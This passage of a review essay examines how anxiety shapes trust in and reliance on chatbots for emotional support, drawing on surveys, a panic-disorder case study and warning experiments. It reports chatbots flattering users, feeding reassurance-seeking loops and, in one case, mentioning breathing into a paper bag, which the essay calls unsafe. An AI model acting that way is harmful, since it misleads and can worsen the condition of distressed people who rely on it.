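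Across 19,930 short messages in the chat histories, attachment anxiety had almost no relationship with how many messages people sent ChatGPT or how many words they wrote. People with higher attachment anxiety did tend to use more emotional language and more words such as "I" and "me". The researchers also read 100 messages from ten people with high attachment anxiety and 100 from ten people with high avoidance. Homework and technical help made up 59% of the anxious group's messages and 77% of the avoidant group's, while self-expression made up 13% and 7%. Some of the anxious group's messages were very personal, including "Can you please love me?" With only ten people in each group, one or two could account for the whole difference, but the messages suggest that anxiously attached people may differ more in what they write than in how much they write.

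They also reported changing their behaviour more because of ChatGPT. The questions were about their writing style, approach to learning and professional communication, so the answers don't show whether they followed its advice about relationships. They may also have worried more about relying on it too heavily, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

*Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* (Wu, Liew and Dorahy, 2025) surveyed 239 US adults who had never used a chatbot for counselling. They read a short news article about chatbot counselling and then rated their trust in it. Attachment anxiety was unrelated to trust, with a correlation of −0.02. It was also unrelated to people's intention to try chatbot counselling before adjustment for age, gender and avoidance. After adjustment, each extra point of attachment anxiety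 on a five-point scale went with 39% higher odds of a stronger intention, though the interval around this estimate runs from about 2% to 90%. If this small effect is real, more anxious people are more interested in trying a chatbot but don't trust it more.

A third result, however, is that attachment anxiety lowered trust. Gillath and colleagues found this for AI in general, including self-driving cars, apps for medical diagnosis and matchmaking services, which is why Wu and colleagues had expected the same effect. In experiments by Gillath's team, heightening people's attachment anxiety lowered their trust in AI, and making them feel more secure raised it. These are the only experiments here that changed people's anxiety and measured the effect on trust, and they contradict the idea that anxiety makes people trust machines too much.

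The three results may all be correct, because each team asked about trust in something different. A fearful person has good reason to be wary of a self-driving car but may still welcome a patient listener. Regular users of ChatGPT can also draw on months of conversations, whereas the participants in the counselling study had only a news article. Wu and colleagues also suggest that they found no link with trust because attachment anxiety affects people most when something threatens a relationship, and a calm online survey poses no such threat. If so, an anxiously attached person's trust in a chatbot might change after a quarrel with a partner, even though the chatbot had not changed. Their trust would then have low temporal specificity, even if it was about right on an average day.

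### Problematic use and seeing the chatbot as human

Several researchers have studied whether anxious people develop problematic use, rather than how much they trust chatbots. Problematic use is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang (2025) surveyed 504 chatbot users in China, most of them young adults. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, and the researchers estimated that emotional attachment to the chatbot accounted for 39% of this link.

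The link also depended on how strongly people saw AI as human, which was measured by their ratings of statements such as "I think AI is alive." After Heng and Zhang accounted for emotional attachment, attachment anxiety was still associated with problematic use, but only among people inclined to see AI as human. Attachment anxiety was also more closely tied to emotional attachment in this group. Someone who fears abandonment and believes a chatbot has feelings may find it harder to close the app. They may also read its warm replies as a sign of goodwill, which would count as trust in its purpose under Lee and See's framework.

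It is less clear that emotional attachment leads to problematic use, because the two were almost impossible to tell apart. Their correlation was 0.80, which is very high for questionnaires meant to measure different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, also describes work that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment to it and difficulty stopping. If the definition of addiction includes attachment, a link between the two is unsurprising.

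Feeling a bond with a chatbot also isn't enough to count as attachment in psychologists' original sense of the word. According to *Human-AI attachment* (2026), a review of how people become close to AI, people seek out an attachment figure when upset, gain the confidence to explore from that figure's presence, and feel distress when separated from them. Some researchers argue that studies of AI should apply these criteria strictly. The scale in the Chinese survey had only four items, including one that asked whether people felt a strong emotional bond with the chatbot or none. Someone could report a strong bond but feel no distress during a week without the app.

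Social anxiety shows a similar pattern. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) reviews a study that linked problematic chatbot use with social anxiety, loneliness and rumination (repeatedly dwelling on the same troubles). The proposed explanation is that socially anxious people avoid company, become lonely, ruminate, and then turn to a chatbot. This order is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it collected data at only one point in time.

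A newer survey found a strong link between social anxiety and dependence on chatbots. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, asked 395 chatbot users in China how much they depended on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions. Differences in social anxiety accounted for 39% of the variation in dependence. The link was a little weaker among people who felt well supported by family and friends. For them, each extra point of social anxiety went with about 0.42 extra points of dependence, compared with about 0.56 among people who felt little support.

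Shen and colleagues stress that dependence in this sense is not addiction. Someone who uses a chatbot for most of their work and is content with it could score high. A high score also does not show over-reliance, because the researchers did not assess how good the chatbots' help was. The modest effect of support from family and friends suggests that socially anxious people may depend on chatbots even when they have others to turn to, perhaps because they can find it hard to talk even to supportive friends.

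### Mental health and problematic use a year later

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, recontacted adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional use of AI in the summer of 2024. In August 2025, 114 of the original 149 answered a survey that included ten questions about problematic use.

A reported mental health condition, loneliness and impulsiveness at the start did not reliably predict problematic use about 14 months later. Of the nine characteristics the researchers tested, only age did, with older participants reporting more problems. The researchers conclude that the idea of a vulnerable, lonely type of user is probably inaccurate, but they call the result inconclusive because the sample was small.

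The second judgement fits the numbers better. The correlation between having a mental health condition and later problematic use was 0.11, and with 114 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.3. People with a condition were more likely to drop out: 74% of those who left had reported one at the start, compared with 47% of those who stayed. The question covered any mental health condition, so it could have missed an effect specific to anxiety. Problematic use was also rare, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale. The follow-up makes a very strong link unlikely in a general sample, but it can't rule out a moderate one among people with severe anxiety.

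People's reasons for using AI predicted problems better. Participants who gave any social reason in 2024, such as relieving loneliness, scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale a year later than those who gave none. The same was true of people who used AI to escape from stress or responsibility. Even people who used it mainly to learn or get things done had more problems if that motive was strong.

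Suh and colleagues then asked whether motives were linked to problematic use because motivated people used AI more or because they used it differently. In 2025 they recorded how often participants used AI and how much they used it "to manage my feelings" or to overcome difficulties. This emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 22%. The researchers estimated these shares separately, so they don't have to add up to 100%. Emotional use mattered more than frequency for every motive they tested.

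This is useful evidence against judging reliance by hours of use, but it doesn't show that emotional use causes problems. The researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The questionnaire they adapted also counts turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so part of the link may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

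The original experiment gives some evidence about causes. In it, 89 people were required to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for purposes such as managing stress and talking through personal struggles, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use or dependence. A few weeks of emotional use, at least when assigned, doesn't seem to start a lasting habit in most people, but people who seek out a chatbot because they are frightened may respond differently.

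### How far the surveys can be trusted

The strength of the link between anxiety and chatbot use varies enormously with what researchers measure.

| Kind of anxiety | What researchers compared it with | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety | Dependence on chatbots | 0.62 | Shen and colleagues |
| Attachment anxiety | Problematic use | 0.48 | Heng and Zhang |
| Attachment anxiety | Emotional engagement with ChatGPT | 0.40 | Wang and colleagues |
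| Any mental health condition | Problematic use about 14 months later | 0.11 | Suh and colleagues |
| Attachment anxiety | Intention to try chatbot counselling | 0.06 | Wu and colleagues |
| Attachment anxiety | Number of messages sent to ChatGPT | 0.05 | Wang and colleagues |

The three largest correlations come from people who rated both their anxiety and their feelings about chatbots in one sitting. Someone who is having a bad week, or who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests, will score higher on both. The correlations are much smaller where researchers counted messages or waited a year between measurements. Measurement method can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also differ in country, kind of anxiety and outcome. Message counts also include many messages about homework, which could hide a real difference in emotional use.

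Like the earlier findings on who uses chatbots for support, even an accurate correlation would not show the direction of causation. Someone who has their difficult conversations only with a chatbot may get out of practice with people and come to fear them more. Chatbot use could also reduce anxiety. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which users' social anxiety fell over four weeks of talking to a social chatbot.

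In the one-year follow-up, loneliness in 2024 had a correlation of just 0.03 with problematic chatbot use in 2025, so there is little evidence that lonely people are the ones who go on to develop problems. When both were measured in 2025, the correlation was 0.29. Loneliness may have grown along with problematic use or followed it, or people's mood on the day may have coloured both answers. A researcher with only the 2025 survey could mistake the correlation for evidence that loneliness drives people to chatbots.

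Surveying only people who use chatbots can also make anxiety appear to affect trust when it doesn't. In a hypothetical example, half of 100 anxious people and half of 100 others trust a chatbot, and everyone who trusts it uses it. Among those who don't trust it, 30 anxious people and ten others use it anyway because they feel they have nowhere else to go. The users are then 80 anxious people, 62.5% of whom trust the chatbot, and 60 others, 83% of whom do. In a survey of these users, anxiety would appear to lower trust. If anxious people instead gave up sooner on chatbots they distrusted, anxiety could appear to raise it. The studies of ChatGPT users and of Chinese chatbot users all left out people who had stopped using chatbots or never started.

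These studies also provide little evidence about general worry, health anxiety or panic, even though people with health anxiety or panic may ask a chatbot the questions with the most serious consequences.

### People whose trust barely moves

Even a reliable link between anxiety and the level of trust would not show whether anxious people can tell good support from bad. Automation researchers have found that people who are more inclined to trust automation can also be better at noticing when it fails. Lee and See describe an experiment that used a questionnaire to sort people by complacency, meaning their general tendency to trust automation. When an automated system's reliability stayed constant, the participants who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored as less complacent detected 18.7%.

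The result is the opposite of what "complacent" suggests, but it resembles findings about trust between people. According to Lee and See, people who tend to trust others are no more gullible than those who don't, and in one study they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. They may deal with others more readily and so get more practice at judging them. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that someone will overlook mistakes, though a single experiment on monitoring a machine can't show that trusting people would also spot a chatbot's bad advice about a relationship. The invented user Cleo, who trusted every function slightly too much but saw all the differences between them, may be more realistic than she appears.

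People also differ in how much their trust responds to a machine's performance. In several studies that Lee and See review, some people's trust changed substantially when the automation became more or less capable, while other people's trust hardly changed. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust both up and down, but present this only as an idea to test. If anxious people's trust hardly changed, they would keep relying on a chatbot after it got worse, or keep avoiding one that had improved. A survey that measured their trust only once would not detect either pattern.

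Researchers could test this by adding an anxiety questionnaire to the quiz experiments with reliable and unreliable advisers. If anxious participants followed the adviser more often regardless of its record, anxiety would be raising their trust or their need for an answer. If they followed good and bad advisers about equally, even after seeing the correct answers, anxiety would be reducing their resolution. To distinguish trust from need, researchers could, for example, ask participants before each decision how likely they thought the adviser was to be right.

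A person's general inclination to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and Lee and See note that its influence usually fades as people gain experience with the particular person or machine. People who use chatbots for support rarely find out whether the advice was good, so the situation can stay ambiguous even after hundreds of conversations. An anxious person's initial trust or suspicion could therefore last much longer than it would with a machine whose failures they can see.

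## Reliance driven by relief, low self-confidence and lack of alternatives

An anxious person can rely heavily on a chatbot while trusting it no more than it deserves. They may keep asking because each answer brings relief that soon wears off, because they doubt they could cope alone, or because they can't afford or reach other help, or can't face talking to another person. Correcting their trust would do little to reduce this reliance, since that trust may already be accurate.

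### How reassurance seeking keeps itself going

Reassurance seeking usually begins with a doubt. Suppose someone with health anxiety notices a headache and thinks of a tumour. They ask whether the headache is dangerous, learn that it almost certainly isn't, and feel better. An hour later they wonder whether they described the pain properly, or whether this headache is the rare exception. The fear returns, and because asking relieved it last time, they ask again.

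Clinical researchers have studied this cycle in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing, unwanted thoughts and feel driven to repeat actions that ease them. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, reassurance makes the feared event seem less likely and less threatening. It also makes the person feel less responsible, because whoever answers would share the blame if something went wrong. But the relief is temporary, and reassurance helps maintain the symptoms in the long term because it stops people from learning that their fears were unfounded. For example, someone who asks about every headache and stays healthy never learns that they would have stayed healthy without asking.

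*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* reports that patients with either condition found seeking reassurance time-consuming, disruptive and hard to resist. They sought it when they took thoughts, feelings or bodily sensations as signs of danger. The study distinguishes this from seeking support, which fewer patients with health anxiety than with OCD reported doing. Chatbots are good at comforting someone after a frightening week, but no answer can give the certainty wanted by someone who asks for the fourth time whether a mole is cancerous.

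Well-calibrated trust may not end this cycle. Suppose a chatbot is right about headaches 95% of the time and the user knows it. Their trust is perfectly calibrated, but if they can't bear a 5% chance of error, they still have a reason to ask again. Asking the same chatbot barely reduces that chance, because the same model is likely to repeat any mistake when it gets the same description. Lower trust could even lead to more use, because a person who thinks the chatbot is right only 80% of the time has more doubt after each answer and so more reason to ask again.

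### Three years of panic and ChatGPT

The most detailed record of a person using a chatbot for reassurance is *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), which studies the ChatGPT conversations of one of its authors, Pan, who has panic disorder. He had 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms between July 2023 and June 2026 and used ChatGPT in 31 of them.

In one episode, Pan felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and feared he might suddenly die. ChatGPT replied that the reading alone did not indicate an emergency and asked about warning signs. Pan measured again, got nearly 160, and asked whether a blood vessel could burst. ChatGPT advised him not to keep checking just to see the number fall. After half an hour he reported that it was "finally" 125/79, and ChatGPT replied that he was treating a normal number as permission to feel safe and should stop there. Pan then said he had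 measured it more than 30 times in that half hour. ChatGPT again asked him to stop, and to follow his doctor's advice on when to measure in future.

This conversation contains most of the cycle, including relief that depended on a number. It also suggests why the cycle can be hard to recognise for the person in it, since each reading looked like new information that justified another question. The records show that the episode eventually passed without medication, but they don't show whether Pan stopped measuring when ChatGPT asked him to.

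Telling Pan when he could stop monitoring did not always end his questions. In January 2026, after Pan tried a new medicine, ChatGPT told him he could stop if his heart rate and blood pressure stayed within certain ranges for the next 48 to 72 hours. He then asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria instead of referring him back to the first. In an earlier episode, Pan mentioned that he had taken his prescribed sedative, and ChatGPT listed its serious side effects. This gave him a new worry and more bodily signs to check just as his original fear was easing.

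Other answers had lasting benefits. ChatGPT once explained that rapid breathing can make the hands and feet go numb, and Pan does not recall numbness troubling him after autumn 2025. An explanation like this can reduce the need for reassurance because the person can use it to answer the same question next time. But the same conversation, the most useful one, also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which is unsafe advice.

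Pan sorted 792 of ChatGPT's replies to him by their main role. ChatGPT mainly reassured him in 114 of them and mainly tried to interrupt his checking in 97, so it did not only reinforce the cycle of checking and reassurance. However, of the 48 times its main role changed from reassurance to something else, it changed to interrupting the checking only seven times. Pan did all the sorting himself, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying models during the study.

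Pan's full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, and he felt less caught up in searching for illnesses than when he used search engines. But he also took medication for most of this time and saw a counsellor every month, so his records don't show whether ChatGPT's reassurance helped, did harm or made no difference.

Pan also came to call friends and family much less often during attacks. One had told him that they still felt tense when he panicked far from home, and might sleep badly for days. A considerate person will ask for reassurance less often when it causes this kind of strain, whereas a chatbot can answer at any hour without getting tired or upset. Friends and family could also help reduce the checking itself, for example by encouraging him to take off the watch that measured his heart rate.

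Pan's records show that the reassurance cycle can happen with a chatbot, but the idea that this keeps people anxious is an inference from clinical research on reassurance in general. Golden and Aboujaoude, cited in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), argue that general-purpose chatbots may reinforce reassurance seeking in anxiety and OCD, but their paper is theoretical. Researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning anxious people to a chatbot that answers every repeated question or to one that helps them stop asking, then measuring their anxiety some weeks later.

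### Trust compared with self-confidence

People also rely on machines because they doubt themselves. Lee and See describe experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, in which operators were more inclined to control a process by hand when they were confident in themselves and distrusted the automatic controller. Operators with low self-confidence were more inclined to use the controller. Reliance therefore depends on how much people trust the machine compared with their own ability to do the task without it.

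*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments of this kind with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant themselves or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. The time-series model described earlier predicted operators' reliance well, but it used both ratings and each operator's general bias, so its success was not due to trust alone.

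In its simplest form, this account implies that a person uses a chatbot whenever their trust in it is higher than their self-confidence. In the invented example below, four people want to calm down after a quarrel. All four know that the chatbot helps 60% of the time.

| | Trust in the chatbot | Self-confidence | Real success rate alone | What they do | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
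| Eva | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Copes alone | 0.7 |
| Finn | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Uses the chatbot | 0.6 |
| Grace | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Uses the chatbot | 0.6 |
| Hugo | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Copes alone | 0.3 |

Eva and Finn trust the chatbot equally, but Eva copes alone while Finn turns to the chatbot. Finn over-relies on it because he underestimates his own ability to cope, which is as good as Eva's. Grace has the same trust and self-confidence as Finn and also uses the chatbot, but she is right to, because it doubles her chance of success. Hugo would benefit from it as much as Grace does, but he is too sure of himself to use it. A researcher who compared their trust with the chatbot's reliability would conclude that all four were perfectly calibrated.

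Lowering Finn's trust would be a poor remedy. If a warning reduced it from 0.6 to 0.4, he would still trust the chatbot more than himself and keep using it. He would stop only if his trust fell below 0.3, half the accurate level, and a warning that strong would also make Grace stop using the chatbot. Raising Finn's self-confidence above 0.6 would change his behaviour without making his trust less accurate.

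Low self-confidence can sustain itself much as distrust of a machine does. Because Finn always turns to the chatbot, he never finds out that he could have calmed down without it. In the clinical account of reassurance, people similarly never learn that they would have been safe without asking.

Research on automation confirms that people can misjudge their own abilities, but many of the errors resemble Hugo's. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) found that very few operators switched to the automatic controller when disturbances made a simulated plant hard to control by hand. The rest kept manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

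Anxious people may be more likely to make Finn's mistake, but the studies of anxiety and chatbot use don't show whether they are. The studies measured how people felt about chatbots and how much they used them, but not how well people thought they could cope alone. How well they would actually cope is even harder to measure, because there is no agreed measure of success for getting through a bad evening.

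Low self-confidence could also affect how people respond to a chatbot's mistakes. In another study that Lee and See review, errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one, where they were less confident of finding their own way. If emotional support works similarly, people who feel least able to manage alone would be slowest to stop using a chatbot that gave them bad advice.

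### Seeing the risks and carrying on

Many people have doubts about chatbots but use them for support anyway. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for their emotional well-being at least once a week, and eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants worried about dependency, privacy and flattery. Several had told their chatbot to stop flattering them, and some had asked it to argue with them more.

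The users continued relying on chatbots partly because the alternatives were expensive or hard to reach. One had stopped therapy because of the cost. Another could not afford $200, or even an online therapy service's reduced rate. People who had moved for work or study had sometimes lost their therapist and their friends at the same time.

Other participants had people to talk to but held back. One felt that friends get "fatigued" by someone who is always complaining. Another felt judged when talking to a real person "even though they're not judging". *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) found similar reasons in Reddit discussions, where people valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgemental, and for letting them talk without the risk of burdening another person. Elon University's May 2026 survey, *The Rise of AI Companions*,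 found that 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a broader category than Pew's. Of those who did, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people.

Fear of judgement can make people prefer a chatbot even if they think a friend would give better advice. Lee and See describe an experiment with a simulated plant in which participants' beliefs about how others saw them affected whether they handed control of a pump to a human partner, but not whether they handed it to an automatic controller. Confiding in someone is far more personal than running a pump, so the effect may well be stronger for emotional support.

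Some of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees kept using chatbots that they thought were making them worse. One said the chatbot encouraged them to dissect every conversation when they could have moved on faster, and wished they had a human to talk to instead. Another said that a chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a therapist had later resolved the problem.

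Vecchione and colleagues conclude that continued use is not evidence of trust. That is fair, but stated doubts aren't good evidence of distrust either. A person may distrust a chatbot's compliments and its owner's handling of their data while trusting it to listen patiently late at night. The researchers also cite an argument that repeated use can make a chatbot feel reliable even to someone who consciously doubts it. If trust is partly a feeling, as Lee and See believe, people may describe their doubts in an interview without revealing their trust.

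A much larger set of interviews suggests that mixed feelings are common among people who value emotional support from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 users of Claude, the company's chatbot, in December 2025. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 16% of interviews and emotional dependence as a harm in 12%. At least one of the two came up in 22%, so about 6% of people must have raised both, roughly three times as many as if the two were unrelated. One man in Argentina described turning to AI at 3am, when his wife was asleep and his psychologist unavailable, to get through the wait for his medication to take effect.

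The interviewer first asked what people hoped AI would do for them and then what might go against those hopes, which probably encouraged them to name drawbacks of whatever they valued. Anthropic argues that this can't fully explain the result, because benefit and harm overlapped more for emotional support than for the four other subjects it compared, such as learning and saving time. People who fear dependence can still trust a chatbot's answers, and someone might fear it because the chatbot helps so much.

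Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which two-thirds used AI regularly but less than half were willing to trust it, so at least one in six used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Jaidka and Cai attribute such heavy use more to convenience than to confidence. But the survey asked about trust in AI in general, so it can't show whether people trusted AI for the particular things they did with it.

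*LLM Use for Mental Health* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 112,698 social media posts. Discussion of chatbots and mental health grew more than fivefold between early 2024 and mid-2025, while its average tone became steadily more negative from early 2025. The newer posts may have come from different people, however, so this doesn't show that individual users kept using chatbots as their opinion of them fell.

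### Whether some users bypass trust

Amat-Lefort and colleagues tested whether people need to trust a chatbot before they use it for emotional support. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models this way. They estimated how closely frequency of use was related to trust and to perceived benefits, both practical and emotional. The table shows the change in reported use associated with a one-point increase in trust or in perceived benefits.

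| Group | Trust | Perceived benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Aged 45 and over | 0.17 (not significant) | 1.18 |
| No college degree | 0.08 (not significant) | 1.22 |
| Undergraduate degree | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Postgraduate or professional degree | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Among people aged 45 and over, and among people without a degree, chatbot use depended strongly on perceived benefits and was not significantly linked to trust. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that these users turn to chatbots because they find them useful rather than because they trust them.

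They found a similar result for people of low social status, but the evidence is weaker. This group consisted of the 190 participants who placed themselves on the bottom four rungs of a ten-rung ladder of social standing, not income. The estimate for trust in this group was 0.15, and its p-value implies a plausible range of about −0.10 to 0.39, which includes the estimate for people in the middle of the ladder (0.36). The overall test for differences between status groups was also not statistically significant, so the researchers describe this finding as exploratory.

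The word "bypass" may also be too strong for the age and education results. People who trusted chatbots more also tended to see more benefits in them, and when two closely related measures are in the same analysis, one can absorb much of the other's effect. Amat-Lefort and colleagues treat trust as a sense that the relationship with the chatbot is safe, and count the chatbot's usefulness separately. By Lee and See's definition, however, someone who turns to a chatbot because they expect it to help them through the night already trusts it, even if they feel no bond with it.

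So older users and those without degrees may base their trust more on what the chatbot does for them. The survey did not measure how much the chatbot actually helped, so their expectations could have been accurate or far too high.

### When such reliance is reasonable

Whether reliance on a chatbot is reasonable depends on the help a person can actually get. In a 2022 survey that Vecchione and colleagues cite, 60% of US therapists were not taking new patients. The average wait for behavioural health services was 48 days in 2025. Someone who is upset tonight can turn to a chatbot, a friend who may be asleep, a helpline or their own resources, or do nothing, but they cannot see a therapist. A chatbot that is much worse than a therapist may still be the best of these options.

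A lack of alternatives does not make every use reasonable, because a chatbot can be worse than nothing. One way to compare the two is:

Value of asking = (chance of helping × benefit) − (chance of harm × size of harm)

Suppose venting to a chatbot helps 70% of the time and makes things slightly worse 10% of the time, and the benefit and harm each have a size of 1. If not asking has a value of 0, asking has a value of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so someone with nobody to talk to has good reason to use the chatbot. Now suppose a chatbot rightly calms a person about chest pain 95% of the time, again with a benefit of 1, but wrongly talks them out of getting urgent care 2% of the time, with a harm of 100. The value of asking is then 0.95 − 2 = −1.05, so using the chatbot to decide whether to get help would be unreasonable, even though its 95% success rate is well above the 70% in the first case.

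This calculation covers one conversation, but reliance can also change which alternatives a person has later. Talking to a chatbot may be the best choice each evening and still leave the person more isolated over time. In the three-week experiment with agreeable chatbots, participants became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. A South Korean user told Anthropic that they had talked to Claude more when a friendship became strained, and had lost the friend as a result.

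Fear of judgement makes it harder to tell what alternatives a person has. If a teenager's parents would mock them, or an employee's colleague would gossip, a chatbot may well be the safest listener. But someone who wrongly expects to be mocked has a better option and doesn't realise it, because they trust other people too little.

Users who rely on a chatbot because they can't afford other support, or are on a waiting list for it, may not be making a mistake. Vecchione and colleagues argue that apparent over-reliance may reflect the failure or absence of other support. For most of their participants, the chatbot filled gaps left by other people rather than replacing those people.

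### How much the trust framework can explain

Defenders of Lee and See's framework can point out that it treats trust as one of several influences on reliance, which also include self-confidence and the effort of using the machine. Lee and See kept trust and reliance separate partly so that researchers would not mistake the effects of these other factors for effects of trust. The framework therefore allows for people who rely on chatbots they doubt.

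This defence works well for low self-confidence. Comparing Finn's trust with his self-confidence explains his over-reliance, and Lee and See explicitly warn that biased self-confidence can distort reliance. But calibration, resolution and specificity describe only his trust, which is perfect on all three, so they don't show what has gone wrong.

The model is less complete on alternatives. An operator in a process-control experiment chooses between the automatic controller and manual control, and both are available at once. The model includes the effort of using the machine but covers less of the price, delay or embarrassment of turning to someone else. Researchers could add these drawbacks by subtracting them from a person's trust in each alternative before comparing it with their trust in the chatbot. The extended model could explain why someone uses a chatbot they think is mediocre, although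 for many users the drawbacks of the alternatives would provide most of the explanation.

Reassurance seeking is the hardest case for the framework. An operator who doubts a controller tends to use it less, whereas a person caught in the reassurance cycle may ask again because they doubt the last answer. The person's goals also conflict. They want to feel certain tonight and to stop worrying in the long run, and a chatbot can reliably help with the first while making the second harder. A definition of trust based on achieving one's goals doesn't specify which goal to judge the chatbot by.

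The defence risks making the framework impossible to disprove if researchers credit trust whenever it matches reliance and blame other factors whenever it doesn't. Lee avoided this by measuring trust and self-confidence repeatedly and testing how well they accounted for what operators did. Researchers could do the same for emotional support by asking people, whenever they feel upset, how likely they think a chatbot is to help, how well they expect to cope alone and who else they could turn to. If trust still predicted who opened the app after accounting for the other answers, correcting it could change how much people rely on chatbots, but otherwise even perfect calibration would leave their use unchanged.

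## Warnings, uncertainty cues and feedback that aim to correct trust

Companies often try to correct users' trust with information such as warnings, source links or signs of how uncertain an answer is. These measures can lower a person's overall trust without helping them tell good support from bad. Of the invented users described earlier, Ana trusted all four of a chatbot's functions at 0.575, and Cleo trusted each function 0.1 more than it deserved. If a general warning lowered every level of trust by 0.1, Cleo would become perfectly calibrated, but Ana would still overtrust the chatbot's crisis judgement by 0.275. If she relied only on functions she trusted at 0.5 or more, she would also give up the breathing exercises, which the chatbot explains well 90% of the time. To improve her resolution, Ana needs information that differs between functions.

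### A boundary warning on an imagined chatbot

*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* reports the most direct test of a warning about emotional support. In March and April 2026, the researchers asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep, study pressure and finding help. They randomly assigned each student to read a description of the chatbot that included a boundary warning, an assurance about how it would protect personal data, both, or neither. The warning was that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy, crisis help or medical treatment, and that users in severe or urgent distress should contact a professional or the emergency services. Students then rated a series of statements from 1 to 5.

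| Average rating | Neither message | Privacy assurance only | Boundary warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the chatbot's limits | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| "Calibrated trust" | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Intention to use it safely | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Over-reliance risk | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

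The warning raised awareness of the chatbot's limits by almost one standard deviation (d = 0.96). It also lowered over-reliance risk, which included following the chatbot's advice without checking with a professional, or putting off getting help because the chatbot seemed useful. Students who were more aware of the limits reported less of this risk (standardised coefficient −0.35). The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the warning's effects, because the researchers randomised who saw the warning but not how aware students became.

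The effect on awareness is less impressive than it looks, because the questions covered much the same points as the warning. Students who had just read that the chatbot could not replace professional care were more likely to agree with that statement. This shows that they read and accepted the message, but not that they would remember it later, during a distressing conversation.

The "calibrated trust" scale does not measure calibration in Lee and See's sense. Its five statements covered balanced confidence in the chatbot as a limited tool, but the researchers could not compare the answers with the chatbot's reliability because the chatbot didn't exist. The privacy assurance also raised the score slightly more than the boundary warning did, although a promise about data is not evidence about the quality of advice. The scale therefore seems to measure something closer to a favourable but sensible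 attitude.

A behavioural measure would avoid this problem. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) subtracts the share of wrong advice people would follow from the share of right advice they would follow. In the study, 61 community health workers in rural India saw mock-ups of chatbots that gave the same information in different voices. On routine questions, the workers accepted 90.5% of right answers and 9.1% of wrong ones from a chatbot that spoke for the health department, a difference of 81 points. When the chatbot told stories about fellow health workers, they accepted 75% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, a difference of −15 points, yet they liked this version best. Each percentage rests on only about 15 answers, and trained workers can recognise mistakes that a distressed student might miss. But the measure captures resolution,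 which the students' ratings could not.

The student experiment also doesn't show whether the warning works for anxious people. The researchers measured distress with questions about recent nervousness, low mood, sleep and concentration, but used it only as a control variable. This can show whether the average effect holds after adjusting for distress, but not whether the warning affects calm and distressed students equally. If it lowered the risk rating by 0.8 points in calm students and by 0.2 in an equal number of distressed students, the average effect would be 0.5 points, close to the one observed. The researchers reported no test for such a difference.

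### Warnings about particular risks

Many chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either a notice of this kind or a series of cards about particular risks. Each card named a risk, gave an example from a conversation about health, and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Depending on the version, the cards covered general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and half of the versions also explained how the models work and why that leads to errors. Everyone then read the same five scripted conversations, including one about depressive feelings and one about loneliness.

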